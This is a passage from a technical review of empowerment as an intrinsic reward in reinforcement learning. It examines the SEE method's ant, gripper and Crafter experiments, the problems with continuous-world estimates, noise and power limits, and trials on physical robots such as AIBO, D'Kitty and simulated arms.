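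The method takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate decoder and value network for every parameter of the skill policy, which can have thousands of parameters. It also needs a model of the dynamics. The agents learned skills from wherever they started, without moving to states that offered more skills. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) had called empowerment "not yet a scalable solution for training general-purpose agents".

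### How SEE scores a state

SEE trains a seeking policy and a skill policy together. In the ant and gripper tests, training repeated these steps:

1. Run the seeking policy for 100 steps. From the state it reaches, draw a random code z and run the corresponding skill for the remaining 300 steps.
2. Train a classifier to recover the code from an earlier and a later state of the run.
3. Train the skill policy to make its codes easier to recover.
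4. Estimate a state's empowerment by averaging the expected classifier scores of eight random skills started there.
5. Train the seeking policy with this estimate as its reward.

The agent runs the skill from wherever the seeking policy stops, so it practices in the states it needs to score. This makes a promising state less likely to get a low score just for lack of data.

Each code is a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. It has two dimensions in the ant tests and nine in the gripper test. For a state s and a later state s₊, the classifier computes

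f = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s)) / 0.1

which uses the same difference between representations as METRA. The score for the code is then

f − ln(average of eᶠ over random codes)

This approximates ln p(z | s, s₊) − ln p(z), the same comparison of probabilities as in VIC's reward.

For example, suppose the codes are directions in a plane and the two representations are 1 apart. If the change points exactly along z, then f is 10, the logarithm of the average is 7.94, and the score is 2.06 nats, as if the classifier could distinguish about eight skills. If the representation doesn't change, every code fits equally well and the score is zero. If it changes in the opposite direction to z, the score is −17.9, a large penalty.

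SEE averages the scores over the rest of the skill's run, giving less weight to later states. In the ant and gripper tests, the weights correspond to an average lookahead of 100 steps. If the learned values are accurate, the average over codes is a lower bound on the effective empowerment of the skills, and therefore on the state's potential empowerment.

VIM has to learn a source distribution over action sequences, but SEE can keep all its codes equally likely. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that SEE loses nothing by doing so, because the skill policy can assign more codes to one behaviour than to another. In the earlier example of four actions, two of which share an outcome, the policy would assign a third of the codes to each of the three outcomes, which gives the same distribution as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

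In practice, SEE's estimate is a lower bound for only part of training. Subtracting the average in the score discourages exploration, so SEE omits it from the skill reward for the first 30 percent of training, phases it in over the next 50 percent, and applies it in full for the last 20 percent. In the ant and gripper tests, SEE also relabels old recordings with other starting states and with the codes that fit them best. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this biases training and makes some skills collapse into one another, but use it because it gets more out of each recording.

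The full score also cannot exceed ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, because SEE approximates the average with 1,024 codes. A state that offers 3,000 skills would score no higher than one that offers 1,024, and Levy and colleagues found almost 3,000 in a simple room.

Ji and colleagues prove that, from a fixed starting state, the mutual information never falls if training alternates between fitting the classifier exactly and improving the skills. They acknowledge that trained networks do not meet those conditions. The case for SEE therefore depends on how its agents performed in the experiments.

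### The ant, the ball and the blocks

The ant moved in a closed arena that contained a ball. In one version of the test, empowerment covered the ant's influence over any of 42 readings, including its joint angles, its position and the ball's position. In the other, it covered only influence over the ball's position. The gripper test used BuilderBench, a simulated block-building environment, and covered only influence over the positions of three blocks.

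The researchers trained every method for 500 million steps on each ant test and 100 million on the blocks. They used five random seeds for SEE and LatentGCE and three for VIM, and evaluated the trained policies over 128 episodes. For SEE, they measured how far the ant or gripper was from its expected target after 100 steps of seeking.

| Test | SEE's seeking policy | VIM | LatentGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
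| Ant, all readings count | Walked to the arena's centre and stayed | Barely moved | Barely moved |
| Ant, only the ball counts | Walked to the ball | Barely moved | Sometimes reached the ball, but kicked it into a corner |
| Gripper, only the blocks count | Moved behind the blocks and stayed | Disturbed the blocks but did not stay near them | Disturbed the blocks but did not stay near them |

After the switch, SEE's skills moved the ant away from the centre in different directions, kicked and dribbled the ball, or knocked the blocks about. Over all of training in the ball test, the ball entered 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares.

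Unlike the biped and the hopper, the ant used its legs to travel. It sensed its own position, and walls made some positions better than others, neither of which was true of the biped. SEE also covered a much longer horizon than the biped's one-step score. Once the ant reached a good position, it stayed there, because more walking brought the seeking policy no benefit.

Ji and colleagues attribute the ant's preference for the centre to the greater freedom of movement away from the walls. But when all readings counted, they included the position of the ball, which sat 1.5 metres beyond the centre. An ant near the centre was therefore also near the only object it could push. Moving the ball to a corner would show how much the open space and the ball each contributed to the preference.

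The ball test has a similar problem, because the ball started exactly at the centre and the ant began 80 percent of the way there from its usual starting area. The skills that kicked the ball are better evidence that the agent learned to control it. In the gripper test, the blocks and the gripper always started in the same positions. The seeking policy learned to reach the blocks, but the test does not show that it could find them elsewhere.

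The gripper did not build anything, although it had the materials for a simple structure. Ji and colleagues describe it knocking the blocks in different directions and don't mention it stacking or arranging them. The score would have registered a stack, because each block's three coordinates include its height. But a skill only has to move the blocks in a recognisable way, which pushing does. The seeking policy would favour a finished tower only if the agent could do more from that state than with the blocks on the floor.

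### How even the comparison was

The gap between SEE and the older methods was large, but the methods differed in more than how they estimated empowerment. Ji and colleagues used their own reconstructions of VIM and LatentGCE. In these versions, LatentGCE estimated empowerment over 100 steps, to match SEE's average, but VIM estimated it over only 30 because its training was unstable.

The shorter horizon can widen the plateau in the middle for the ant, as it can for the ball in a box, so even an exact 30-step estimate would give the ant less reason to go all the way to the centre. But if the walls were within reach of the starting area near a corner, the shorter horizon would not explain why VIM's ant barely moved from there.

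LatentGCE had the longer horizon but a harder problem. The standard simulated ant has eight motors, so 100 steps of actions consist of 800 numbers, which the network compressed to 32. Few such sequences make the ant walk. SEE's skills react to the ant's posture at each step, which can make them much easier to learn than long fixed sequences, even in a simulation without randomness.

The methods also used different learning algorithms. In these tests, SEE trained its policies with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, here from a store of up to 10 million steps, while VIM and LatentGCE used proximal policy optimisation, which learns mainly from recent experience. Some of SEE's advantage may therefore come from getting more use out of the same number of steps.

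VIM's estimates were also erratic and became very large early in training, and the researchers had to replace negative values with zero before using them as rewards. Its failure may therefore be due more to this implementation than to variational lower bounds in general, especially since SEE also relies on such a bound. The complete SEE method worked on these tasks while the reconstructed older methods did not, but the experiments do not show how much of the difference came from the estimator.

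### Achievements in Crafter

Crafter is a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, not a physics simulator. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights enemies. Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a faster version, where the agent chose among 17 actions and received 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition. The agent could see only part of the map, so its networks included a memory. Each episode began with 100 steps of seeking, followed by up to 900 steps of one skill.

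Crafter defines 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. SEE's agents reached an average of 7 to 8 of them per episode without any reward for them. This average, the main measured result in the game, comes from five training runs, each evaluated in 128 randomly generated worlds. The researchers did not test VIM or LatentGCE in Crafter.

Ji and colleagues report that C-TeC, the best earlier method without a task reward, reached about 5.5 achievements. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) developed C-TeC in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. It rewards the agent for actions whose later consequences are hard to predict, which is almost the reverse of skill learning, where the agent is rewarded when its code can be inferred from the outcome. C-TeC had outperformed three other exploration methods in Crafter. In a separate maze test, a simulated humanoid trained with C-TeC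 escaped by jumping over a wall, so a task-free reward other than empowerment can also produce elaborate behaviour.

SEE's higher score may be partly due to more training experience or a better reinforcement learning algorithm. Ji and colleagues report their result for 1 billion steps, the number used for C-TeC, but their list of settings gives 2 billion for SEE. Neither number includes the extra simulated runs for training the classifier, which add 0.9 steps for every ordinary step, so even with 1 billion ordinary steps, SEE would have used 1.9 billion steps of simulation. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

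Agents trained on the game's own reward can get much further. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists only four achievements that a standard reward-trained agent could not learn: collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie, and making an iron pickaxe or an iron sword. This result concerns which achievements the agent could learn at all, while SEE's figure is an average per episode, so the two are not directly comparable.

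The count of 7 to 8 also combines both phases of the episode, in which the agent first seeks empowerment and then uses it. In one illustrated episode, most of the kinds of achievement appeared in the second phase. Under the seeking policy, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, it slept and woke up, made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on the skill it used.

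### Resources, shelters and survival

In Crafter, only the agent's influence over its inventory counted, so a state's score reflected how many different inventories the agent could reliably bring about from there. Collecting wood can raise the score because the agent can keep the wood or use it for a table or one of several tools. Experiments in the small worlds barely tested this kind of preparation. But the researchers made materials central to the score by choosing the inventory, so the gathering was less surprising than it would have been if every reading had counted.

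Average estimated empowerment rose during training, along with the number of achievements. That rise alone does not show that the agent was finding better states, because better skills also raise the estimate in states it already visits. Changes within an episode are more informative. In traces from one training run, the estimate rose as the seeking policy gathered materials, while the skills were not being trained. Ji and colleagues describe this as accumulating empowerment, which the skills then spend.

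The evidence for shelters comes from selected examples. Early in one training run, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. The researchers call this building a house and show other arrangements of placed tiles from the remaining four runs. They do not report how often agents built such enclosures or whether those agents lived longer. They also describe house-building as one of the skills, so the seeking policy may not have chosen to build for the sake of future options. In Salge and colleagues' block world, by contrast, the agent chose every action for its effect on empowerment.

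Other examples from a single run show the agent dodging and killing zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues contrast this agent with one that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. They report that the second agent learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, though they give no achievement counts for it.

The contrast suggests that the agent did not make tools and other objects simply as a by-product of trying to stay alive. It does not show that the agent needed an accurate estimate of empowerment to survive, because death ends the episode, as a fall does in many walking simulators.

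## When a high empowerment estimate goes with poor behaviour

SEE's ant walked to the centre of its arena, but one change to the method raised the ant's estimated empowerment and made its behaviour worse. Either an inaccurate estimate or the definition of empowerment itself can cause this. Under that definition, an agent in a continuous world without noise has infinite empowerment if it can make even the smallest controlled movement.

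### How tiny movements earn high scores

The ball on a line could reach about 20 distinguishable positions over a stretch of 2 units. A ball confined to 0.002 units could reach as many if its sensor were a thousand times finer. Doubling the sensor's resolution adds one bit of empowerment in either case, and the definition sets no limit on resolution.

Salge and colleagues show the limit of this process with a channel that copies the action A, a number between 0 and 1, to the sensor reading S. The mutual information is h(S) − h(S | A), where h is differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. If every action is equally likely, h(S) is 0. The action determines the reading exactly, so h(S | A) is minus infinity and the mutual information is infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single noiseless action could carry any amount of information.

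Fine resolution also changes which kinds of influence count most. The table compares an agent that can move one position reading over 10 units with an agent that can only twitch three joints, each over 0.01 units:

| Smallest difference the sensors detect | One position, range 10 | Three joints, range 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.001 | 13.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 0.0001 | 16.6 bits | 19.9 bits |

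Each doubling of the resolution adds one bit for the position and three for the joints, so twitching eventually gives a higher empowerment estimate than changing position. A body that could both walk and twitch would in principle get credit for both. But twitching is much easier to learn than walking, and once twitches score highly, little pushes training towards anything else.

### Noise and limits on power

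The simplest remedy is to add noise, as Jung and colleagues did in their simulations, but someone has to choose the size below which differences do not matter. Ji and colleagues add noise to the states only when they train SEE's classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant and 0.01 for the blocks. They add none in Crafter, where the inventory consists of whole items. All 42 of the ant's readings get the same 0.05. Unless the readings are rescaled first, that is 5 centimetres for a position in metres and about 3 degrees for an angle in radians.

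Sorting the readings into bins also limits the resolution, but it can create false differences in influence between positions. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time and whose position is rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can step into either of two bins, while at 1.0 every step leaves it in the same one, so it appears to have more influence at 1.5. Noise creates no such boundaries, and it favours outcomes that are far apart because these overlap less than neighbouring ones.

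Noise alone does not keep the capacity finite if the actions can be arbitrarily large, because the agent could space its outcomes so widely that the noise no longer mattered. Methods based on the Gaussian channel therefore also limit the average squared size of the actions to a fixed power P. This limit also depends on the noise, because if even one combination of sensor readings had none, the best source distribution would put all its power there and the capacity would be infinite again.

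Changing the power limit can reverse the empowerment ranking of two states. Suppose one state has a single direction of influence with strength 4, and another has two directions with strength 1.5 each. With a power of 0.5, the first state scores 0.79 bits and the second 0.46. With a power of 10, the first scores 2.68 bits and the second 3.09.

Salge and colleagues found that giving a simulated pendulum a stronger motor could reverse its behaviour. With little power, the hanging position had low empowerment and the pendulum swung up. With more power and a suitable time step, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. They suggest that an agent with a strong motor can rest at the bottom because it can still reach everything from there. The upright pendulum, the most common demonstration of empowerment, therefore depends partly on how much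 power the researcher gives the motor.

That number also corresponds only loosely to the limits of a real machine. Salge and colleagues limit the average square because it makes the calculation tractable. A robot arm is more likely to have hard limits, such as an acceleration between −4 and +10 metres per second squared. Salge and colleagues knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under such limits when there are several motors and the sensor noise is correlated.

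### The logarithm of reachable volume

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, remove the infinity by algebra. They take a world without randomness and add normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation ε to the outcome S′. For small ε, the capacity is approximately

C ≈ max h(S′) − ln(ε√(2πe))

As ε shrinks, the second term makes the capacity grow without limit, but it does so equally in every state. Dropping it leaves the ranking of the states unchanged. The first term is largest when the outcomes are spread evenly over everything the agent can reach, so the score of a state x becomes

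E(x) = ln(volume the agent can reach in time T without a collision)

An agent's empowerment score is 0.69 nats (1 bit) higher in a state from which it can reach 2 cubic metres than in one from which it can reach 1 cubic metre, regardless of sensor resolution.

The derivation assumes that the motion is deterministic and the noise is small and the same in every state. It also works only if the reachable regions have the same number of dimensions. A flat region has no volume, so its score would be minus infinity, and volume cannot be used to compare the one position with the three joints in the table above. Daubt and Redder avoid this problem in practice by measuring only the volume of final positions, which means deciding that only position counts.

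To estimate the volume for a drone, Daubt and Redder simulate 150 one-second trajectories from its current state. They draw the smallest convex shape around the end points, then subtract similar shapes around the end points of trajectories that would crash. Because the trajectories start at the drone's actual speed, a drone flying fast towards a wall scores lower than one hovering in the same place. The horizon, or length of each trajectory, matters more than the number of trajectories. If it is too long, every trajectory ends in a crash, and if it is too short, the score carries little information. They set it to the time the machine needs to stop from its top speed.

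They then multiply the score into a task reward:

r = exp(−distance to target) × ln(c × volume)

A smaller c requires more free space before the reward becomes positive. With c = 0.5 the volume must exceed 2, and with c = 10 it need only exceed 0.1. The formula has an odd side effect in cramped places, where the logarithm is negative and getting closer to the target lowers the reward.

In a simulated maze, a ball trained on the task reward alone took a short, narrow path and often collided, while a ball trained on the combined reward took a longer and wider one. The second test put a simulated drone, with a laser scanner, in front of an obstacle whose width and position changed between episodes:

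| Reward | Success rate over 100 maps | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| Combined, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| Combined, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| Combined, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

With c = 0.5, the drone also spent 86 percent less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone with the task reward.

This is better evidence about safety than Zhao and colleagues' two-tunnel experiment, because here a collision ended the episode. But Daubt and Redder compared the combined reward only with the plain task reward. A simple bonus for keeping away from walls might have done as well, and they acknowledge that they ran no ablations, significance tests or comparisons with leading safety methods. They also trained no agent on reachable volume alone, so the experiments do not show how one would behave without a target.

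### What happened when Ji and colleagues changed SEE

Ji and colleagues ran several ablations on SEE, each removing or replacing one part of the method to find out what that part contributes. They trained each variant three times and the full method five times. They measured behaviour separately from estimated empowerment, for example by the ant's distance from the centre, so the two can be compared.

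SEE's classifier uses only the difference between the representations of an earlier and a later state, so it can recognise a skill only if the skill keeps moving the representation in its own direction. The first ablation replaces it with a more flexible network that takes both states and can attach any skill to any pair of them. When all the ant's readings counted, this change raised the estimated empowerment, but the seeking policy ended far from the centre and the skills moved the ant less. When only the ball counted, the skills barely moved it, and the ball entered 280 of the arena's one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for the full method.

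Ji and colleagues explain that the flexible classifier can fit the collected data so closely that the policies exploit its sensitivity. The added noise did not prevent this problem in these runs. The gripper was less affected, and its seeking policy still reached the blocks.

The second ablation brought SEE closer to the definition, which counts only what the agent can still influence from the start state. SEE's default for the ant takes any state during a skill as the earlier state. By then the agent's position may already reveal the skill, and the classifier gets credit for that information as well. The two quantities are related by

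I(Z; S, S₊) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; S₊ | S)

where Z is the skill, S and S₊ are the earlier and later states, and only the last term is empowerment in the strict sense. To isolate it, Ji and colleagues copied the state at which the seeking policy stopped, ran newly drawn skills from it, and trained the classifier only on those runs. Since the skills were drawn at random, the start state revealed nothing about them.

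With the strict version and all readings counted, the ant barely moved under its seeking policy. The estimated mutual information was still high because the classifier had learned to tell skills apart by small disturbances. When only the ball counted, the ant still approached it but did not kick it as far. For the gripper, the strict version worked about as well as the default. In Crafter, by contrast, where the strict version is the default, the looser version still reached high achievement counts even though its empowerment estimate collapsed.

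A third modification affected when SEE subtracts the average over random codes from the skill reward. In the earlier two-dimensional example, doubling the change in the representation raises the score from 10 to 20 without this subtraction, but only from 2.06 to 2.41 nats with it. Without the subtraction, the agent therefore keeps being rewarded for larger changes in the representation after the skill is already easy to recognise.

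In Crafter, the most successful agents were trained on the raw score throughout. They reached more than 9 achievements, compared with 7 to 8 for the full method, but their learned values no longer estimated a bound on empowerment. Agents trained on the full score throughout reached far fewer achievements. In the ant and gripper tests, the choice of score made little difference.

Ji and colleagues trained the skills and the seeking policy in separate episodes from the same start. The skills worked from the usual start, but the seeking policy ended far from the targets for the ant, the ball and the blocks. It was rewarded for reaching states where the agent had never practised its skills. Even so, average estimated empowerment rose during training in the ant and gripper tests, as it did for all the variants.

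The badly behaved ants may have scored highly for either of two reasons. The classifier may have memorised its training data, in which case the estimate was above the true value. Or the skills may really have been distinguishable by tiny movements, in which case the estimate could have been right and empowerment itself was a poor guide to behaviour. Running the trained skills again and checking how often the classifier recognises them would help to separate these explanations. Comparing estimates across variants would not help because, as Ji and colleagues warn, the variants use different objectives and regularisation, and their values are not on a common scale.

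### Who decides what counts

Restricting the readings that count towards empowerment removes many trivial ways to score well. An ant whose score depends only on the ball's position gains nothing by twitching its legs. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues left out the agent's health, hunger and thirst, because a skill that reliably made these worse would have been as recognisable as one that improved them.

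This arguably brings human knowledge into a reward that is supposed to need none. Someone who knew nothing about football would have no reason to single out the ball. In Crafter, 16 of the 22 achievements put an item into the inventory or take one out, so counting the inventory steers the agent towards the events researchers use to judge it. Salge and colleagues openly recommended such steering in 2013, suggesting that an agent be given a location sensor to make it concentrate on changing its location.

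The defence is that empowerment has always been relative to a sensor. Klyubin and colleagues' agent lost its attraction to the box when they removed the box's position from its readings, and no one regarded either version as wrong. Animals also perceive only part of their surroundings. Salge and colleagues argue that some limit on sensing is necessary, because an agent that could sense every action it had ever taken could distinguish all its action sequences, and every state would have the same score. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that knows and can do everything has no reason to prefer one situation to another.

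This defence suits Klyubin and colleagues' experiment better than SEE. Their agent could not sense the box at all, whereas SEE's policies receive every reading and only the classifier is limited to a selection of them. The ant senses its joints, but the researchers decided that its influence over them does not count. That decision is a value judgement, and a sensor limit need not involve one.

Restricting which readings count is still a much weaker instruction than an ordinary reward. Counting the ball indicates that it matters but not where to put it, and the agent still had to learn how to approach and kick it. The restriction also does not explain everything, since the full method took the ant to the centre when all 42 readings counted. In Crafter, SEE's agents had no reward for particular achievements but did, in effect, have a hint about where to look for them.

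An automatic process could in principle make this choice. Klyubin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve sensors that maximised the empowerment of an agent on a grid, with a small penalty for each sensor. The agent could detect a substance most concentrated at the centre of the grid. Near the centre, the best sensors located it in two dimensions, while further away they gave only its direction. The result depended on the agent's starting position and the size of the penalty, so the experimenters still had choices to make. An ant whose sensors evolved in this way might well end up with very good sensors for its own joints.

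### When more options do not help with later tasks

People often justify empowerment by saying that it prepares an agent for tasks it does not yet know. Salge and colleagues listed this as a hypothesis in 2013. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a version of it for worlds with a finite number of states and show that it does not extend to continuous worlds in general.

In the finite version, an agent has learned a set of skills from some start state. It then receives a randomly drawn reward function and picks the skill that earns the most under it. The reward in each state is an independent normal variable with a mean of zero, and no state is more likely than another to be valuable. If J is the average return of the best skill and I is the mutual information between skills and later states in nats, then

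J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

so J is at least about half of I. A single fixed behaviour would earn zero on average, which means that the whole return comes from having a choice.

This is a guaranteed minimum, and a state with higher empowerment can still be the worse place to wait for a task. Ji and colleagues give an example with two start states, and the following one is similar. From the first state, the agent can go to either of two places with certainty. From the second, it can aim for any of three places, but it reaches its target only 80 percent of the time and ends up in each of the other two 10 percent of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. But if the reward in each place has a variance of 1, the best choice earns 0.56 on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second. The ranking reverses because unreliability reduces mutual information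 more than it reduces the average return.

In continuous worlds the guarantee can disappear. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which each of K skills moves the agent in one step to its own destination, where it stays. All the destinations lie inside a ball of radius ε. With a discount factor γ, empowerment is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With a million skills, a γ of 0.99 and a ball with a radius of one millimetre, the agent has 19.7 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill changes the average reward by less than 0.002 per step when distance is measured in metres.

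The proof shows that some continuous worlds are like this, but not that most are. It assumes perfect precision, so sensor noise of a centimetre would make nearly all of the million skills indistinguishable and remove most of the empowerment. It also assumes smooth rewards, but when someone dials a combination lock, a millimetre can decide whether the safe opens, and the ability to make a million precise movements is very useful. An agent that doesn't know its future tasks cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

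A second limitation is that, even in finite worlds, the guarantee shrinks when some rewards are more likely than others, and it can fall to zero. Suppose an agent can choose among K destinations, and in every task all of them are equally valuable. Its empowerment grows with K, but having the choice does not increase its reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' control panel is a practical version of the same problem, because it has vast influence over things its user does not care about.

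Both results strengthen the case for restricting which parts of the state empowerment measures. If designers know that future tasks will depend on where the ball is, measuring influence over the ball brings empowerment closer to usefulness. But this restriction relies on knowledge about rewards, which the original hypothesis was meant to avoid.

### Learning which parts of the world respond

An agent might be able to learn for itself which readings matter. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies what a skill classifier learns about the states it receives. The paper divides a state into three parts. The first, such as the agent's own position, responds to the agent's actions. The second, such as the wind around a drone, does not respond to the actions but changes their effects. The third, such as static on a screen, neither responds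 to the actions nor changes their effects.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can always reach maximal empowerment with skills that ignore the third part, the static. The static carries no information about which skill the agent is using, and reacting to it does not make any new futures reachable. Skills that react to the static may also reach maximal empowerment, so proving that the learned representation ignores it requires further assumptions, chiefly that the policies and the classifier use no more information than they need.

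It is harder to guarantee that the representations keep everything that affects control. The proof requires that the relevant part of the world has no randomness, that empowerment is measured after a fixed number of steps, and that for any two outcomes there is some state from which the agent can reach both in that number of steps. Bastankhah and colleagues show that without such conditions, the representations can miss features that affect control.

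In tests of the idea, the observations in a maze, an ant simulation and an image-based kitchen simulation included meaningless numbers that changed gradually over time but had no effect on anything else. The learned representation was roughly a thousand times more sensitive to the real parts of the state than to this noise. A second agent, trained on an ordinary task reward using the frozen representation, did better than one that received the raw, noisy observations. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the agent's position almost perfectly from the representation.

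The experiments used skills from METRA, whose objective is based on distance, so they support the theory less directly than experiments with an empowerment estimator would. Bastankhah and colleagues treat METRA as a mutual-information method, citing later work that connects it to mutual information.

The structure that helped SEE's ant also has a drawback. SEE, like METRA, uses one representation for both start and end states, but a start state matters for what can happen next, while an end state matters for how the agent got there. For example, an agent reaches a door in the same way whether the door is randomly locked or open, but its options afterwards differ. In a small example with two outcomes that offered identical futures, forcing the classifier to treat them as the same end state reduced the estimated empowerment from 0.69 nats to 0. Sharing a representation can therefore hide real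 influence, yet the ablation with the flexible classifier suggests that the ant learned better behaviour under this restriction.

Learning through control deals with distractions that the agent cannot affect, but the ant can affect its twitches and the Crafter agent can affect its hunger. A representation that kept everything controllable would keep both, and someone would still have to decide whether they should count.

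## Tests on physical robots and drones

No physical robot appears to have learned its behaviour from a neural estimate of empowerment alone in a published trial. Researchers have calculated empowerment from a robot's recorded data, used it to refine how a robot carries out an assigned task, and taught legged robots skills with related objectives. Several papers seem to go further, but their robots were simulated or were given a goal.

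### Measuring empowerment on a robot dog

In the 2008 experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and moved only its head. Every two seconds it tilted its head to a random angle, and an infra-red sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front. A book was in front of the dog for part of the time. The recording contained 1,000 actions and lasted about 33 minutes.

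The researchers sorted the tilts and distances into 2 to 15 bins each and calculated the channel capacity from tilts to distances. Depending on the number of bins, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits when they ignored whether the book was there, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits when they treated the data with and without the book separately. The separate calculation gives higher values because the same tilt can produce different readings with and without the book, so mixing the two situations makes the tilts harder to tell apart.

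A further experiment tested whether a program could detect the book using only the robot's own data. The program had one bit of memory, which it updated after every action from the tilt, the sensor reading and the bit's previous value. An evolutionary search looked for the update rule that gave the highest empowerment when the calculation used this bit instead of the book's true state. Where the book made a clear difference to empowerment, the best rules usually did almost as well as using the true state.

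The dog moved at random throughout, so the experiment tested empowerment as a measurement, not as a way to choose actions. The highest values may be overestimates. The 15 tilt bins, 15 distance bins and two states of the book make 450 combinations, so 1,000 actions provide only about two examples of each, and small samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. The two-second wait ensured that each action's effect did not depend on the previous action, but a walking robot cannot pause like this in mid-stride.

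### Robots that work with people

The European project CORBYS used empowerment to help a robot choose where to go. *Information-Theoretic Measures as a Generic Approach to Human-Robot Interaction* (Salge, Glackin and colleagues, 2014) describes a mobile robot that followed a human co-worker. The robot had to stay at a certain distance from the person, and among the many positions that met this requirement, the planner favoured those with higher empowerment. The planner used a fast approximation of empowerment for continuous worlds, not a neural network.

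The robot moved to places where it had more room to manoeuvre, even when it was already at the right distance. When the person walked through a space the robot could not enter, the robot started going around the obstacle earlier than one without empowerment. It also kept away from walls, corners and dead ends, as agents in the small worlds did.

The paper does not make clear how much of this happened on the physical robot. It illustrates the behaviour with a computer image in which coloured blocks represent the robot, the person and the obstacles. It mentions "preliminary testing on actual robots" in one sentence, without giving measurements or identifying the behaviours tested.

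The project's other demonstrator was a gait-rehabilitation system that was still in development. It consisted of a mobile platform and a powered orthosis, a motorised brace that helps a patient move their legs. Salge and colleagues planned to estimate the patient's empowerment as well as the robot's, so that the robot would give only as much support as the patient needed. They also wanted to compare how much the patient's muscles and the robot's motors each influenced leg movement. The paper reports no trial with patients.

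### Robot arms in simulation

In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran all their experiments in simulation, using models of two real robots, Fetch and PR2. In the main tasks, the robot had to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere, and it received a task reward only when the object was high enough. They added a reward for one-step empowerment over the object, leaving the robot's own joints out of the empowerment calculation so that it could not earn this reward just by moving its body.

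An untrained arm rarely touches the object, so it collects little data about how it can influence the object. Dai and colleagues therefore began with a strong reward for outcomes that were hard to predict, and gradually gave more weight to empowerment. With this combination, the arm learned to lift objects faster than with two methods that rewarded only novelty or uncertainty. It was also the only method with which the arm learned to pick up the cylinder from above without knocking it over first.

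In a separate test, the robot had to move an object to a target on the table or in the air. Three of the ten runs with empowerment reached nearly 100 percent success. Hindsight Experience Replay, an established method for tasks with rare rewards, learned faster at first, but none of its ten runs reached 60 percent. It mostly learned to push the object to targets near the table.

Dai and colleagues also combined empowerment with DIAYN in a test with five skills. DIAYN alone taught the arm to move in different directions without touching the box, while the combination produced skills that pushed or lifted it. These results suggest that empowerment can help a robot arm learn, but the training used 40 to 60 simulated robots in parallel, so it gives no evidence about real ones.

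### Skills learned on a real quadruped

The strongest hardware evidence for learning without a task reward comes from skill learning, although skill learning does not direct the robot to states with high empowerment. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot, directly on hardware. They adapted DADS, which rewards skills for having predictable and distinct effects, to reuse older experience. In simulation, the adapted version needed as little as a quarter of the data the original needed.

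Two D'Kitty robots, each with 12 motors, trained in a walled area 4 metres on each side. Cameras tracked their positions, and cables connected them to power and a computer. The training took 20 hours over three days, including maintenance. It produced about 300,000 steps of data, which at ten steps a second is a little over eight hours of movement. The robots' behaviour changed in stages:

- Within the first hour, they learned to stay upright.
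- For the next few hours, they moved around mostly at random.
- After five or six hours, they had a regular gait but could not reliably control its direction.
- After about 16 hours, they could reliably walk in several directions.

The first stage is weak evidence that the skill reward produces balance, because an episode ended when the robot tilted more than 25 degrees. The researchers say the robot learned to stay upright to make its episodes longer. They also gave the network that predicted each skill's effects only the robot's horizontal position, which encouraged skills that moved the robot horizontally.

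In 20 trials of randomly chosen skills, the trained robot covered an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once. A planner could also combine the skills to get the robot to a marked goal without further training.

The robots had no task reward, but they needed a lot of human help. People set them back on their feet, tightened screws and sometimes replaced motors. Limiting the drive signal to about half its maximum prevented the motor failures. As the robots became more mobile, collisions became more likely, so the researchers continued with only one robot. They later enlarged the area, but it still ran out of space, and they shortened its episodes from 200 steps to 60. This eventually harmed its learning, and they stopped while the reward was still rising.

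### Skills transferred from simulation

Training in simulation avoids most of this wear, but the resulting movements must be gentle enough for a real machine. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, point out that METRA always rewards the largest possible change in its learned representation. A walking robot then learns almost exclusively fast movements, which most hardware cannot perform safely. Their reward instead asks for a change of a particular size:

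r = 1 / (1 + σe), where e = |N(φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z|²

Here z is the skill code, φ is the representation of a state, N is the number of steps in an episode, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error e grows. In a 300-step episode, a code of length 50 corresponds to a change of about 0.17 per step, and a code of length 10 to about 0.03. The code's length therefore controls how fast the robot moves, and the code's direction controls where it goes.

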